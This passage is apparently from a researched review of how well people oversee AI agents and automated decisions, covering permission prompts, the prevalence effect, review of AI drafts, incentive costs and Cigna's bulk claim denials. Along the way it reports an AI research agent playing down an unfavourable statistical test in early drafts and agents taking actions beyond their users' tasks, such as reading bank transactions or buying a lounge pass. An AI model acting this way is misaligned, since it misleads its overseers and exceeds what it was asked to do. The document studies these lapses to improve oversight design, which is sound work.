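### An independent experiment with better results

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the closest independent experiment. Participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks they had set, and seven, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

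The 34 people who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of the seven unnecessary actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, for a false-alarm rate of about 6% and a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8. Thirty of them approved one of the seven, a phone call to the airport, perhaps because they found it helpful. They blocked 68% of the other six.

These people did much better than Anthropic's testers, for several possible reasons. They read a description in plain language instead of a command, and they made only 18 decisions. Deciding what to allow was also their whole task rather than an interruption to other work. And 39% of the actions they saw were ones to question, while Anthropic's testers had a single planted command among what could be dozens of harmless prompts.

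### Approval in everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. The company takes this as a sign that many people click by reflex, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe commands. On its own, the figure is weak evidence of reflexive approval. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect checker would approve 99.9% of commands, more than users do. Careful and careless users have similar approval rates when nearly every command deserves approval, so the planted command is much more informative.

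Users' settings are clearer evidence that people want to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to let almost anything through. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Some of these users may have been working in an isolated environment where little could go wrong, so the figures don't show that they were careless.

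Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This is only weak support for the experiment's result, because users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

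### Do people look harder at fewer, larger decisions?

Claude Code can also propose a plan before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. This difference alone does not establish that people scrutinise a decision more when it is rarer and matters more, or that designers should replace many small prompts with a few large ones.

The figures don't establish this, because a plan contains many choices. If a plan contained 16 choices and users objected to each one 3% of the time, the rate at which they reject single commands, they would reject 1 − 0.97^16, or 39%, of plans without looking any harder at each choice.

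Users may also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to error, since rejecting a draft is an easy way to ask for something simpler or in a different style. Of the 203 developers surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 65% said they intervene because the agent has misunderstood the task, 54% because its approach is wrong or too complicated, and only 34% because it is about to run a risky or destructive command. Many rejections probably reflect disagreements about the task or the approach, and a user who reads a plan for its approach could still miss a dangerous step in it.

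Yan's experiment is a more direct test of reducing the number of prompts. In a second group, an AI model allowed eight safe actions automatically and passed the other ten to the participants. Seven of those ten went too far, and participants blocked only 53.9% of the seven, slightly less than the group that saw all 18 prompts. The small difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that cutting the prompts made people more careful. However, 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the result is weak evidence about a programmer on the hundredth prompt of the day.

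A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They mostly chose "ask me". They then approved 67% of the overreaching actions that came up, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action. Yan did not isolate the reason. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the danger.

A better test would put the same dangerous step in a plan for some users and in a permission prompt for others, then compare how many in each group catch it.

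### What developers report about themselves

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 practitioners answered questions about permission requests:

| Statement about permission requests | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| I read them carefully | 47.7% |
| I skim them | 33.6% |
| I approve by default | 20.6% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| I check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
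| I check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |

Nearly half of the practitioners say they read requests carefully, while only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers stopped the dangerous command. The groups are different, so the gap doesn't prove that the practitioners overrate themselves, though people often do. Someone can also read a command carefully and not see what is wrong with it. If most developers slow down for deletions and surprises, many should have noticed a clearly dangerous command among routine ones. They may intend to be selective but approve requests too quickly to notice which kind each one is.

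Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful when approving its actions. Among developers who told Wu and colleagues that they carefully review most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approve at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference is not significant. This measure is fairly broad, because it includes someone who often approves internet access without close review but reads every deletion request. The rate for individual types ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

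Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and get more tired of prompts. Developers who inspected the line-by-line record of changes approved several risky types of action less casually, possibly because they had something concrete to compare the request with.

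People who do check may also choose the wrong check. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people overseeing agents who ran tests and inspected output but failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about as confident on tasks where they tended to miss the defects as on tasks where they tended to find them.

### The prevalence effect

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) was motivated by tasks such as finding knives in luggage or tumours in mammograms. In the study, people looked for tools among other objects on a noisy background. When tools were rare, people were much faster to decide that no tool was there. Wolfe and others later used realistic X-ray images of luggage, and people missed 46% of rare targets.

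Rarer targets are even harder to find. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a mobile game in which players screen luggage for 78 kinds of forbidden item. Players missed most of the items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

| Task | How common the target was | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Tools on a noisy background | 50% of images | 7% |
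| Tools on a noisy background | 1% of images | 30% |
| Luggage X-rays | Rare | 46% |
| Luggage game | Over 1% | 8% |
| Luggage game | Under 0.15% | 73% |
| Dangerous command in a permission prompt | One per session | 86% |

The rarity of harmful requests probably explains part of the result for permission prompts. Developers learn that almost every prompt is harmless, so they need stronger evidence before rejecting one and spend less time looking for it. Professional experience may not prevent this, since Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between novices and professional searchers in how far rare targets shifted their threshold for reporting a target.

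The rarity of dangerous commands is unlikely to explain all of the misses. The testers missed the planted command far more often than people in laboratory searches missed targets that appeared 1% of the time, although the command was meant to be obvious. People in search experiments know what the target looks like and that their job is to find it, whereas the testers were trying to finish a coding task. Most testers who saw the command early in the session also approved it, before the session could have taught them that danger was rare. They may have picked up the habit of approving prompts from using agents at work.

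In experiments, feedback after each answer strengthens the effect. Developers also don't get that feedback, but they see the agent carry on without anything visibly breaking, which may influence them in much the same way.

### Making rare dangers easier to notice

Many obvious remedies have failed in the laboratory. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including a forced delay before answering and live feedback about which parts of the picture people had not yet viewed. Experiments with two searchers gave mixed results. A forced pause before each approval might therefore annoy developers without making them safer.

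Motivation helps somewhat. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people did better when they cared about the task for its own sake, and *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards also helped, though rarity had a stronger effect. These findings suggest that developers would do better with their own code than the testers did, but not that they would catch most dangerous commands. According to Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, people can't overcome the low prevalence effect just by telling themselves that the search is important.

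The most promising remedy is to plant targets so that they are less rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task, and only bursts of searches with frequent targets and feedback increased detection of the rare ones. The bursts also raised false alarms. Becker and colleagues instead scattered 50 planted targets among 250 ordinary searches, 10% of which contained a real target. People found more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

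But the benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones. When people searched for both a T and an O, planting mostly Ts helped them find Ts much more than Os. Planted deletion commands might therefore make a developer better at noticing deletions but no better at noticing a command that publishes a password. The 50 planted targets also increased the number of searches by 20%, and people who are already tired of prompts would be reluctant to accept a similar increase.

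Airports project fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags, mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance. A software company could do the same with permission prompts, as Anthropic's vendor did, and measure how often its own developers approve a dangerous command.

Some misses in search experiments are hasty responses that people correct if they get the chance. Developers often can't, because the command runs as soon as they approve it. Holding risky commands for a few seconds after approval, or making them reversible, would give developers time to notice their mistakes. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more freedom, more than half of the answers were requests for limits on what agents can do, a clearer view of what they are doing, or a way to undo it.

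## Professionals reviewing AI drafts and recommendations

A user answering a permission prompt reviews a single command. A consultant who asks an AI model for a report on a client's expansion plans has to decide whether several pages are fit to send. This is also verification, but the consultant has no list of possible errors to check for. A figure may come from the wrong year, or the report may leave out a risk the client needs to know about.

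### Errors that nobody has listed

Someone reviewing an AI draft has to decide what to check, whereas a cockpit checklist names each control and usually its correct setting. There are few clues in fluent text to where the errors are. Maxim Topaz, who leads a Columbia University team developing AI for healthcare, routinely used AI tools to polish his papers. Fortune (2026) reports that one tool inserted a fabricated source, and that Topaz found out only when the journal asked about it. Looking up a reference takes a minute, but he had asked for help with grammar and formatting and had little reason to expect a new reference.

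Experts reviewing without a checklist can miss a lot. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw the experimenters had inserted. Reviewers there judge a paper as a whole, so the result is a baseline for review without a checklist and doesn't test how people read AI text.

Missing information is probably the hardest error to notice. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from the paper. The study tested AI systems rather than people and did not count false alarms, but people may well have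 the same difficulty with omissions. A checklist item such as "does the report give the sample size?" could help by reminding reviewers to look for information the text doesn't mention.

Checking can also take nearly as long as writing. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who each get an AI draft of a one-page brief that takes 90 minutes to write by hand. The brief uses figures from three companies' filings. One analyst compares the draft with the filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. To check a figure, the first analyst has to open the filing and find the number, which is much of the work of writing the brief. Checking a judgement, such as whether a market will grow, may mean redoing the analysis.

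The time experts spend reviewing AI output limits how much time AI can save. In one workflow in GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, an expert reviews every output. Lijo calculates from GDPval's figures that review time alone would cap the speedup from GPT-5, a 2025 model, at 3.6 times, however quickly the model writes.

### Thirteen models, one average grade

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports a randomised trial with more than 500 managers, consultants and data analysts. Each participant got one of 13 AI models or no AI, and did tasks such as revising a financial report or evaluating a vendor's contract. The average task took 26 minutes. Graders with over five years' experience in the field marked the work out of 7. Participants earned $15 per task, or $30 if the work scored 5 or more.

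To compare people against the models, Merali used only tasks that involved analysis and writing but no outside tools. He also had graders mark answers the models produced on their own.

| | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker models | 3.3 to 3.7 | About 4.3 |
| Strongest models | About 5 to above 6 | About 4.3 |

People without AI averaged 3.52. Work submitted with AI help scored about 4.35, with no visible difference between models (p ≈ 0.85 for a trend). Merali concludes that people improved the weak drafts and made the best ones worse.

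This result is about editing and doesn't measure error detection, because Merali planted no errors and the graders gave each piece of work a single overall mark. Someone who corrects a wrong figure but rewrites a clear argument badly could score lower than someone who submits the draft unread. We also can't tell from the mark whether a person missed an error in the draft or introduced a new one.

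It is also unclear whether participants ever saw the better drafts. They may have asked the model for help with only part of the task, and on average they rated their use of it at 3.59 out of 5. If they did have a draft worth 6, submitting it unchanged would have earned the bonus, but their average score of 4.35 was too low for it. Perhaps they couldn't tell that the draft was better than their revision, which would be a serious problem for a reviewer. The flat average is also a bit uncertain, since 500 people split evenly over 14 groups would be only about 36 in each.

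### Planted errors in AI suggestions

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people in the United States, hired online, to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a suggested value "according to the AI", which the researchers had actually chosen. Reviewers marked the value correct or incorrect. They saw ten tables, and the results cover the last seven, four of which had a deliberately wrong value.

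| Planted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| A misspelt number, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| A real value from the wrong year or emissions category | About 77% |
| A value that broke one of the rules for what counts | 31% |

A reviewer can catch the first two kinds of error by comparing the suggestion with the table. The third requires applying a rule, for example that the figure must cover the whole company. Nurses in the double-checking trial similarly caught a wrong vial much more often than a wrong dose. Every screen showed reviewers four conditions for a correct value, in effect a very short checklist, but they still missed 69% of the errors that broke one. Reviewers didn't have to tick the conditions off, so they may not have read them each time.

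In addition, 79% of reviewers flagged a correct value as an error. Recognising it as correct required knowing about two methods of counting emissions from electricity.

Reviewers spent about as long on wrong suggestions (54 seconds) as on correct ones (55 seconds), so an employer could not have identified the missed errors from review times. Reviewers with favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors. It made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, which suggests that a short run of obvious failures does not make people more careful.

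The reviewers were not professionals, and with four errors in seven tables, the findings for each type of error are based on very few examples. The high error rate probably helped reviewers catch a larger share of the errors than they would in most offices, because people miss more errors when errors are rare (the prevalence effect).

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. They randomly told each teacher that the mark came from a colleague or from an AI system. A list beside the exercise labelled each of the five answers correct or incorrect. The fair mark was 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where one was correct. A teacher who kept the suggested mark would be 3 points off in either version.

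| Suggested mark | Average distance from fair mark, colleague's mark | Average distance, AI's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label widened the gap for harsh marks by 0.30 points, or 22% (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50). The label made no significant difference for lenient marks.

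Teachers' marks were still 1.4 to 1.9 points from the fair mark, whoever had supposedly given the suggested mark, although they could have found the fair mark by counting the correct answers and doubling the number. The label saying who gave the mark therefore explains only a small part of the remaining error. Teachers may have stayed close to any number they were given, but they may also have had reasons to reject the arithmetic, such as thinking that some answers deserved more weight. A group that graded the exercise with no suggested mark would have helped to separate these explanations. Because the study measures distance from the fair mark, the 22% is not a miss rate.

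### Automation bias and explanations

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of examining the evidence oneself. A person who approves a wrong AI suggestion does not necessarily show this bias, because they might have approved the same suggestion from a colleague. Beck and colleagues labelled every suggestion as AI-generated, so their participants' misses could come from automation bias, difficult tables or a general reluctance to disagree. Goulas and colleagues compared AI and human labels, and found automation bias only for harsh marks.

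Their explanation is less convincing than the result. Megalokonomou, quoted in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, says that when an AI is strict, "people read that as competence". In the statistical analysis, perceived ability accounts for much of the effect. But teachers rated the AI's ability lower than a colleague's whether the marks were harsh or lenient. They also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so they may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

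A common proposal is to have the AI explain its suggestions. Researchers testing this have to count over-reliance (accepting a wrong suggestion) separately from under-reliance (rejecting a right one), as Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) do in their study of how tutors and novices judge AI suggestions under different styles of explanation. A persuasive explanation could make people accept more suggestions, both right and wrong. If most suggestions are right, overall accuracy would then rise even as people missed more of the errors.

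The evidence reviewed here does not establish that explanations reduce automation bias. Neither planted-error study varied them, and Goulas and colleagues leave the question to future experiments. Beck and colleagues cite a study in which misleading explanations made people perform worse even when the AI's suggestion was correct. Lijo cites experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) in which people weighed the effort of checking against what was at stake. This suggests that an explanation should help mainly when it makes checking easier. For example, citing the page and row of a filing where a figure appears would save the analyst most of the search, while a paragraph arguing that the figure is plausible would add text to verify.

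### Three human decisions in a research project

The best contrary evidence comes from *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026), in which human review seems to have worked well. An AI model carried out complete social science studies using four datasets, from choosing a question to drafting the paper. In 100 runs it worked without supervision. In another 100, fixed computer code prepared the data and did the statistics, and a person had to approve the research question, the method and finally publication. Three experts then looked for critical defects, such as a question the data could not answer or an invented reference.

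The experts found failures in 72% of the unsupervised runs and 16% of the controlled ones. The difference was largest for a set of population registers from Qing-dynasty China, where failures fell from 88% to 16%, perhaps because the model had seen little about that dataset in training.

To separate the two changes, Zhu and colleagues did another 80 runs, 20 for each combination:

| Share of runs that failed | With human decisions | Without human decisions |
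|---|---|---|
| Fixed code for data and statistics | 20% | 35% |
| AI-written code | 45% | 70% |

Adding the human decisions prevented three failures in 20 runs with fixed code and five in 20 with AI-written code. Both differences could be due to chance, though both favor adding the human decisions. Using fixed code instead of AI-written code prevented five failures with the human decisions and seven without them, so removing a source of error helped at least as much as reviewing for it. Dosing apps similarly remove a source of error by doing the arithmetic for nurses.

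The 16% failure rate also depends on how the researchers counted. They recorded a success if the person refused to approve a flawed study. That is reasonable for measuring whether bad work gets out, but someone who refused every study would score perfectly. The experts judged that 35 of the 100 controlled runs lacked a credible method, yet only 16 runs counted as failures. At least 19 seriously flawed runs were therefore not counted as failures, presumably because the person had stopped them. In the unsupervised runs, 69 lacked a credible method, so the controls roughly halved the number of studies with a bad method. Refusals account for much of the rest of the improvement.

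The experts did not know which version had produced each study, but only the controlled version could produce a record that ended in a human refusal. Zhu and colleagues also didn't measure how long people spent on each decision or how often they rejected sound work.

One of their examples shows why people may do better here than when reading a finished draft. The AI proposed to measure how a health insurance scheme for rural China affected inflammation by comparing rural people with urban ones. This works only if the two groups were following similar trends before the scheme began. The fixed code tested that and found a clear difference. The AI played this down in early drafts, but the person refused to approve publication. That person had a computed test result as well as the AI's fluent text, and had only three decisions to make in the whole project.

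### How much to ask of the reviewer

None of these studies varied the number of checks a reviewer of AI output had to make, or compared review with and without a checklist. Zhu and colleagues compared three decisions with none, and Goulas and colleagues gave every teacher the same list. In a direct test, professionals would review the same AI drafts with the same planted errors, and only the number of items on their checklists would differ, with one group getting no list.

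Beck and colleagues came closest to testing procedure complexity, by varying how much work it took to reject a suggestion. Half of the reviewers only had to mark a wrong value as incorrect, and the other half also had to enter the right one. The second group rejected fewer suggestions. They missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy was about the same as the first group's (68% compared with 66%, with no difference after adjustment). In signal detection terms, the extra work seems to have changed their criterion more than their sensitivity.

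Making an AI draft harder to reject than to accept is a bad design if misses do much more harm than false alarms, as they often do. A designer could make the two equal work by letting reviewers flag an error without having to fix it. An independent check would also do this, but it would use up most of the time the AI was supposed to save.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran workshops in which 12 people with grading experience checked an AI's marks on two exercises, each with 41 student answers. They had 20 minutes for all 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this slow and frustrating because, as one said, "You still had to read everything".

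They then turned to checking a selection. Some proposed checking full marks, zero marks and unusual answers, where they expected the AI to do worse. Others wanted to find students who would fail because the AI had been too strict. Some preferred whatever was easiest or most fun to check, which probably has little to do with where the errors are.

Reviewing only students who narrowly failed could prevent the most harmful mistakes, but it would miss every undeserved pass. Faas and colleagues collected opinions and interface designs but did not report how many wrong marks people found, so we don't know whether any method of selection worked better than regrading as many answers as time allowed.

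The graders' own designs reflect the same difficulty. One group separated finding errors from fixing them. Two groups left out a button to accept or reject each answer, to avoid going back to regrading. Omitting the button would reduce clicking but make it harder to tell afterwards which answers anyone had looked at.

### When a check pays for itself

A check is worth the time if catching errors early saves more time than the check takes. Suppose a consultant spends 10 minutes checking each draft. An error takes 10 minutes to fix if she finds it and 600 minutes to sort out if it reaches the client, so each catch saves 590 minutes.

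If the reviewer catches 82% of errors, as those in Beck and colleagues' study did with misspelt numbers, the ten-minute check saves an average of 0.82 × 590, or 484 minutes, for every draft that contains an error. The check saves time overall if more than 2.1% of drafts contain an error (10/484). If she catches only 31%, as they did when a value broke a rule, more than 5.5% of drafts must contain an error for the check to save time.

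Lijo extends this to the question of how long to check. In his model, a reviewer who keeps looking finds an error after an average of κ minutes, and the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). Fixing it takes R minutes, and missing it costs c minutes. Checking is worthwhile only if the share of drafts with an error is above

κ / (c − R)

With κ at 5 minutes and the other values unchanged, the threshold is 5/590, or 0.85%. Above that rate, the reviewer should keep checking until the chance that the draft still has an undetected error falls to 0.85%. The last two columns below give the average total time per draft, in minutes, spent checking and fixing or lost to missed errors.

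| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Drafts that go out with an error | Total cost with the check | Total cost without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% | 18.3 | 60 |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 0.85% | 14.4 | 30 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% | 5.9 | 6 |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% | 3 | 3 |

When the share of AI drafts with an error falls from 10% to 1%, the client sees as many errors as before because the reviewer checks less. This saves the reviewer time, but quality improves only when the AI is good enough for its drafts to go unchecked.

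The reviewer has to know the error rate for this to work. If 10% of drafts have an error and the reviewer believes it is 1%, she checks for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3. She appears to save about 12 minutes on each draft, but the extra missed errors make the total loss 33.5 minutes higher. Underestimating the AI by the same factor loses only about 7 minutes. Establishing that an AI is good enough to leave unchecked is also slow, because somebody would have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%.

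Lijo's model assumes at most one important error per draft and ignores false alarms. It also assumes that more time always makes the reviewer more likely to find the error, which is doubtful for someone who doesn't understand the rule the draft breaks. He tested part of the model on an AI reviewer checking briefs with nine figures. When he told it that the drafts were wrong a tenth as often as they really were, it checked seven fewer figures, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. This test doesn't show whether people adjust their checking in the same way.

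### The rising price of vigilance

The break-even calculation includes everyone's costs, but the reviewer usually bears only the effort of checking, while someone else deals with the client if an error is missed. The employer therefore has to give reviewers an incentive to check carefully. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, argue that this incentive gets more expensive as AI gets better, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. Knowledge at Wharton summarises their argument.

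*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) sets out the problem in a simple form. The final work is wrong only if the AI makes an error, with probability p, and the person fails to detect it. Suppose careful reading catches 80% of errors, and the reviewer would need £2 per draft to make the effort worthwhile. The employer can't see effort, so it pays a bonus whenever the final draft is correct. Careful reading raises the chance of a correct draft by only 0.8 × p, so the bonus has to be at least £2 divided by that amount:

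| Drafts with an AI error | Bonus needed per correct draft |
|---|---|
| 10% | £25 |
| 1% | £250 |
| 0.1% | £2,500 |

The employer would have to pay this extra amount on almost every draft, because almost every draft is correct whether or not anyone reads it. At some point it makes more sense to pay nothing extra and accept the occasional error. Bastani and Cachon suggest that a company might even prefer a less reliable AI, because it would keep reviewers engaged.

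The result depends on how the employer pays. If it paid the bonus only for errors the reviewer caught, the bonus would have to be just as large, but the employer would pay it so rarely that the average cost would stay at £2 per draft. At an error rate of 0.1%, though, a careful reviewer would wait 1,250 drafts on average for a bonus, and many people would presumably give up long before then. Someone would also have to confirm that each catch was a real error. Planting known errors would help with both problems, since reviewers would earn bonuses more often and the employer would already know where those errors were. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* likewise looks for payment rules that avoid the rising cost.

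Another option is to make the AI's errors easier to predict. Bastani and Cachon recommend AI that is reliably strong at some tasks and reliably weak at others, so that people know where to look for errors. Several graders in the workshops asked for something similar, a confidence score for the AI's marks, and one said she would start where the AI was least confident. This would help only if the AI's errors are concentrated where its confidence is low. Reviewers who worked in that order would check a confident, well-written draft with an invented reference last.

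The paradox is a theoretical argument, and the experiments provide little evidence on how people respond to pay. Beck and colleagues offered half of their reviewers a chance of a bonus and found no meaningful effect on accuracy. But the bonus was only £0.75, and it went to the most accurate tenth, so most reviewers had little reason to expect it.

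## Insurance denials signed in bulk, and laws that require human review

Employers can usually decide how carefully their staff check AI drafts, but the law requires human review of some automated decisions. In many US states, a health insurer can't refuse a claim on medical grounds until one of its doctors has reviewed it. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, describes how doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, carried out this review.

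### How PxDx handled a claim

When a doctor bills Cigna, the claim includes a code for the test or treatment and a code for the patient's diagnosis. For each procedure, Cigna kept a list of the diagnoses for which it would pay, and its PxDx software (short for "procedure to diagnosis") checked the two codes against that list. Cigna automatically paid the claims that matched and sent the others to a medical director, a doctor employed by the company, who signed the denials.

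In 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had a $350 blood test for vitamin D because of bone pain. The test confirmed a deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay. The medical director who signed the denial letter denied about 60,000 claims in one month. According to former employees, Cigna's medical directors signed denials in batches without seeing patient records. One former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to sign 50 denials.

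Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The table below shows how much work those claims would have taken if doctors had spent longer on each one. It assumes that a full-time doctor works about 320 hours in two months.

| Time per claim | Total for 300,000 claims | Full-time doctors needed |
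|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 hours | 0.3 |
| 10 seconds | 833 hours | 3 |
| 1 minute | 5,000 hours | 16 |
| 5 minutes | 25,000 hours | 78 |

One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Even if she had done nothing else, she would have had only 9.5 seconds for each.

Both Cigna and its critics describe PxDx as matching codes against a fixed list, so the case is evidence about bulk approval, not about the failures of modern AI. A language model would make different mistakes, but a doctor who signs 50 denials in a few seconds would presumably miss those too.

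### Cigna's reply and the lawsuits

Cigna disputes much of this. In *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, Cigna said it used PxDx for only about 50 low-cost procedures, paid 94% of the claims automatically, and gave its doctors no incentive to deny the rest. In a press release, Cigna (2023) added that the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it, and that most patients pay nothing extra. Doctors can also resubmit a claim with a corrected code. According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, Cigna said a physician reviews each unmatched claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time.

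These points about how much harm PxDx did are reasonable, but the 94% doesn't show that the review was careful, because the doctors signed off on the other 6%.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

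In March 2025 the judge dismissed the patients' main claim for benefits because they could not identify any plan term that required Cigna to pay or prohibited a system like PxDx. He let some of them pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duty to act in members' interests and had broken California's unfair competition law. Three of the six named plaintiffs had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

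A fourth plaintiff left the case in August 2026, according to the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026), leaving two. Later that month, the parties proposed in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) to give the plaintiffs until 29 October to ask the court to let them represent a wider class of patients. By then, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and a similar case was under way in Connecticut. The filings record no finding on whether the 1.2-second figure is accurate or the review was lawful.

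### Why a willing reviewer would still miss errors

Even a careful, competent doctor could hardly have done much better under the conditions former employees described.

The biggest obstacle was that the doctors could not see the patient's file. The reason to pay van Terheyden's claim was in his medical record. A doctor who sees only the codes and the policy can confirm that they don't match, but the software has already established that. In the terms used for nuclear plants, the two checks are almost completely dependent. This is a problem even if Cigna's account of what its doctors saw is accurate, and more time would not have solved it. A doctor might notice an outdated policy or an obviously wrong code, but not that a patient's circumstances justify the test.

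Access to the file is not enough either. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

Batch approval makes agreeing much easier than disagreeing. One signature denies 50 claims, while paying one of them presumably requires the reviewer to pick it out and give a reason. Beck and colleagues found that reviewers rejected fewer suggestions when rejecting took more work, and the difference in effort is much larger here.

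Targets for speed or volume add to the pressure. Each month Cigna sent its medical directors a scorecard showing how many PxDx claims they had handled, though ProPublica doesn't report a formal quota. Such a scorecard can discourage careful reading even if it doesn't reward denials. A doctor who spent five minutes on each claim would finish about 3,800 in two months and would look slow beside a colleague who had handled 121,000.

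Careful review might also have cost more than many of the denials saved. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, screened by a nurse and reviewed by a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list and estimated that denying 17,800 claims a year would save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial, which is probably less than a proper review would have cost.

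Reviewers of AI output can face similar pressure without anyone intending it. In *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, Tate and Yang describe organisations where someone can use an AI tool to produce a 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which an expert then needs hours to correct. Some reviewers "let it go" because they can't keep up. This evidence comes from a panel discussion rather than a measurement, but it fits the review overload that He and colleagues found at a software company.

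### What the law asks of the reviewer

California's Health and Safety Code restricts who may deny care as medically unnecessary. Patients suing Cigna argue that section 1367.01(e) requires licensed physicians, not computers, to make that decision. SB 1120, an amendment in force since January 2025, bars AI systems, algorithms and other software tools from denying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other competent health professional must decide, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

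This rule is fairly specific about what the reviewer has to look at, which matters more than requiring a signature. Whether PxDx is an "algorithm" is also less important under this rule, because code matching is surely a software tool. But the rule sets no minimum review time and doesn't require insurers to show that their reviewers catch wrong denials. Other states use broader language. Connecticut, for example, requires a "reasonable investigation based on all available information", according to Healthcare Dive.

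The European Union's AI Act covers many more kinds of decision. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
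- interrupt the system or stop it

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work where it would be disproportionate.

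Requiring two people to check "separately" may not make their checks independent. The nurses in Sydney rarely kept theirs independent, even with a detailed policy. Two officers who both know that the system reported a match, and perhaps its confidence score, are primed in the same way.

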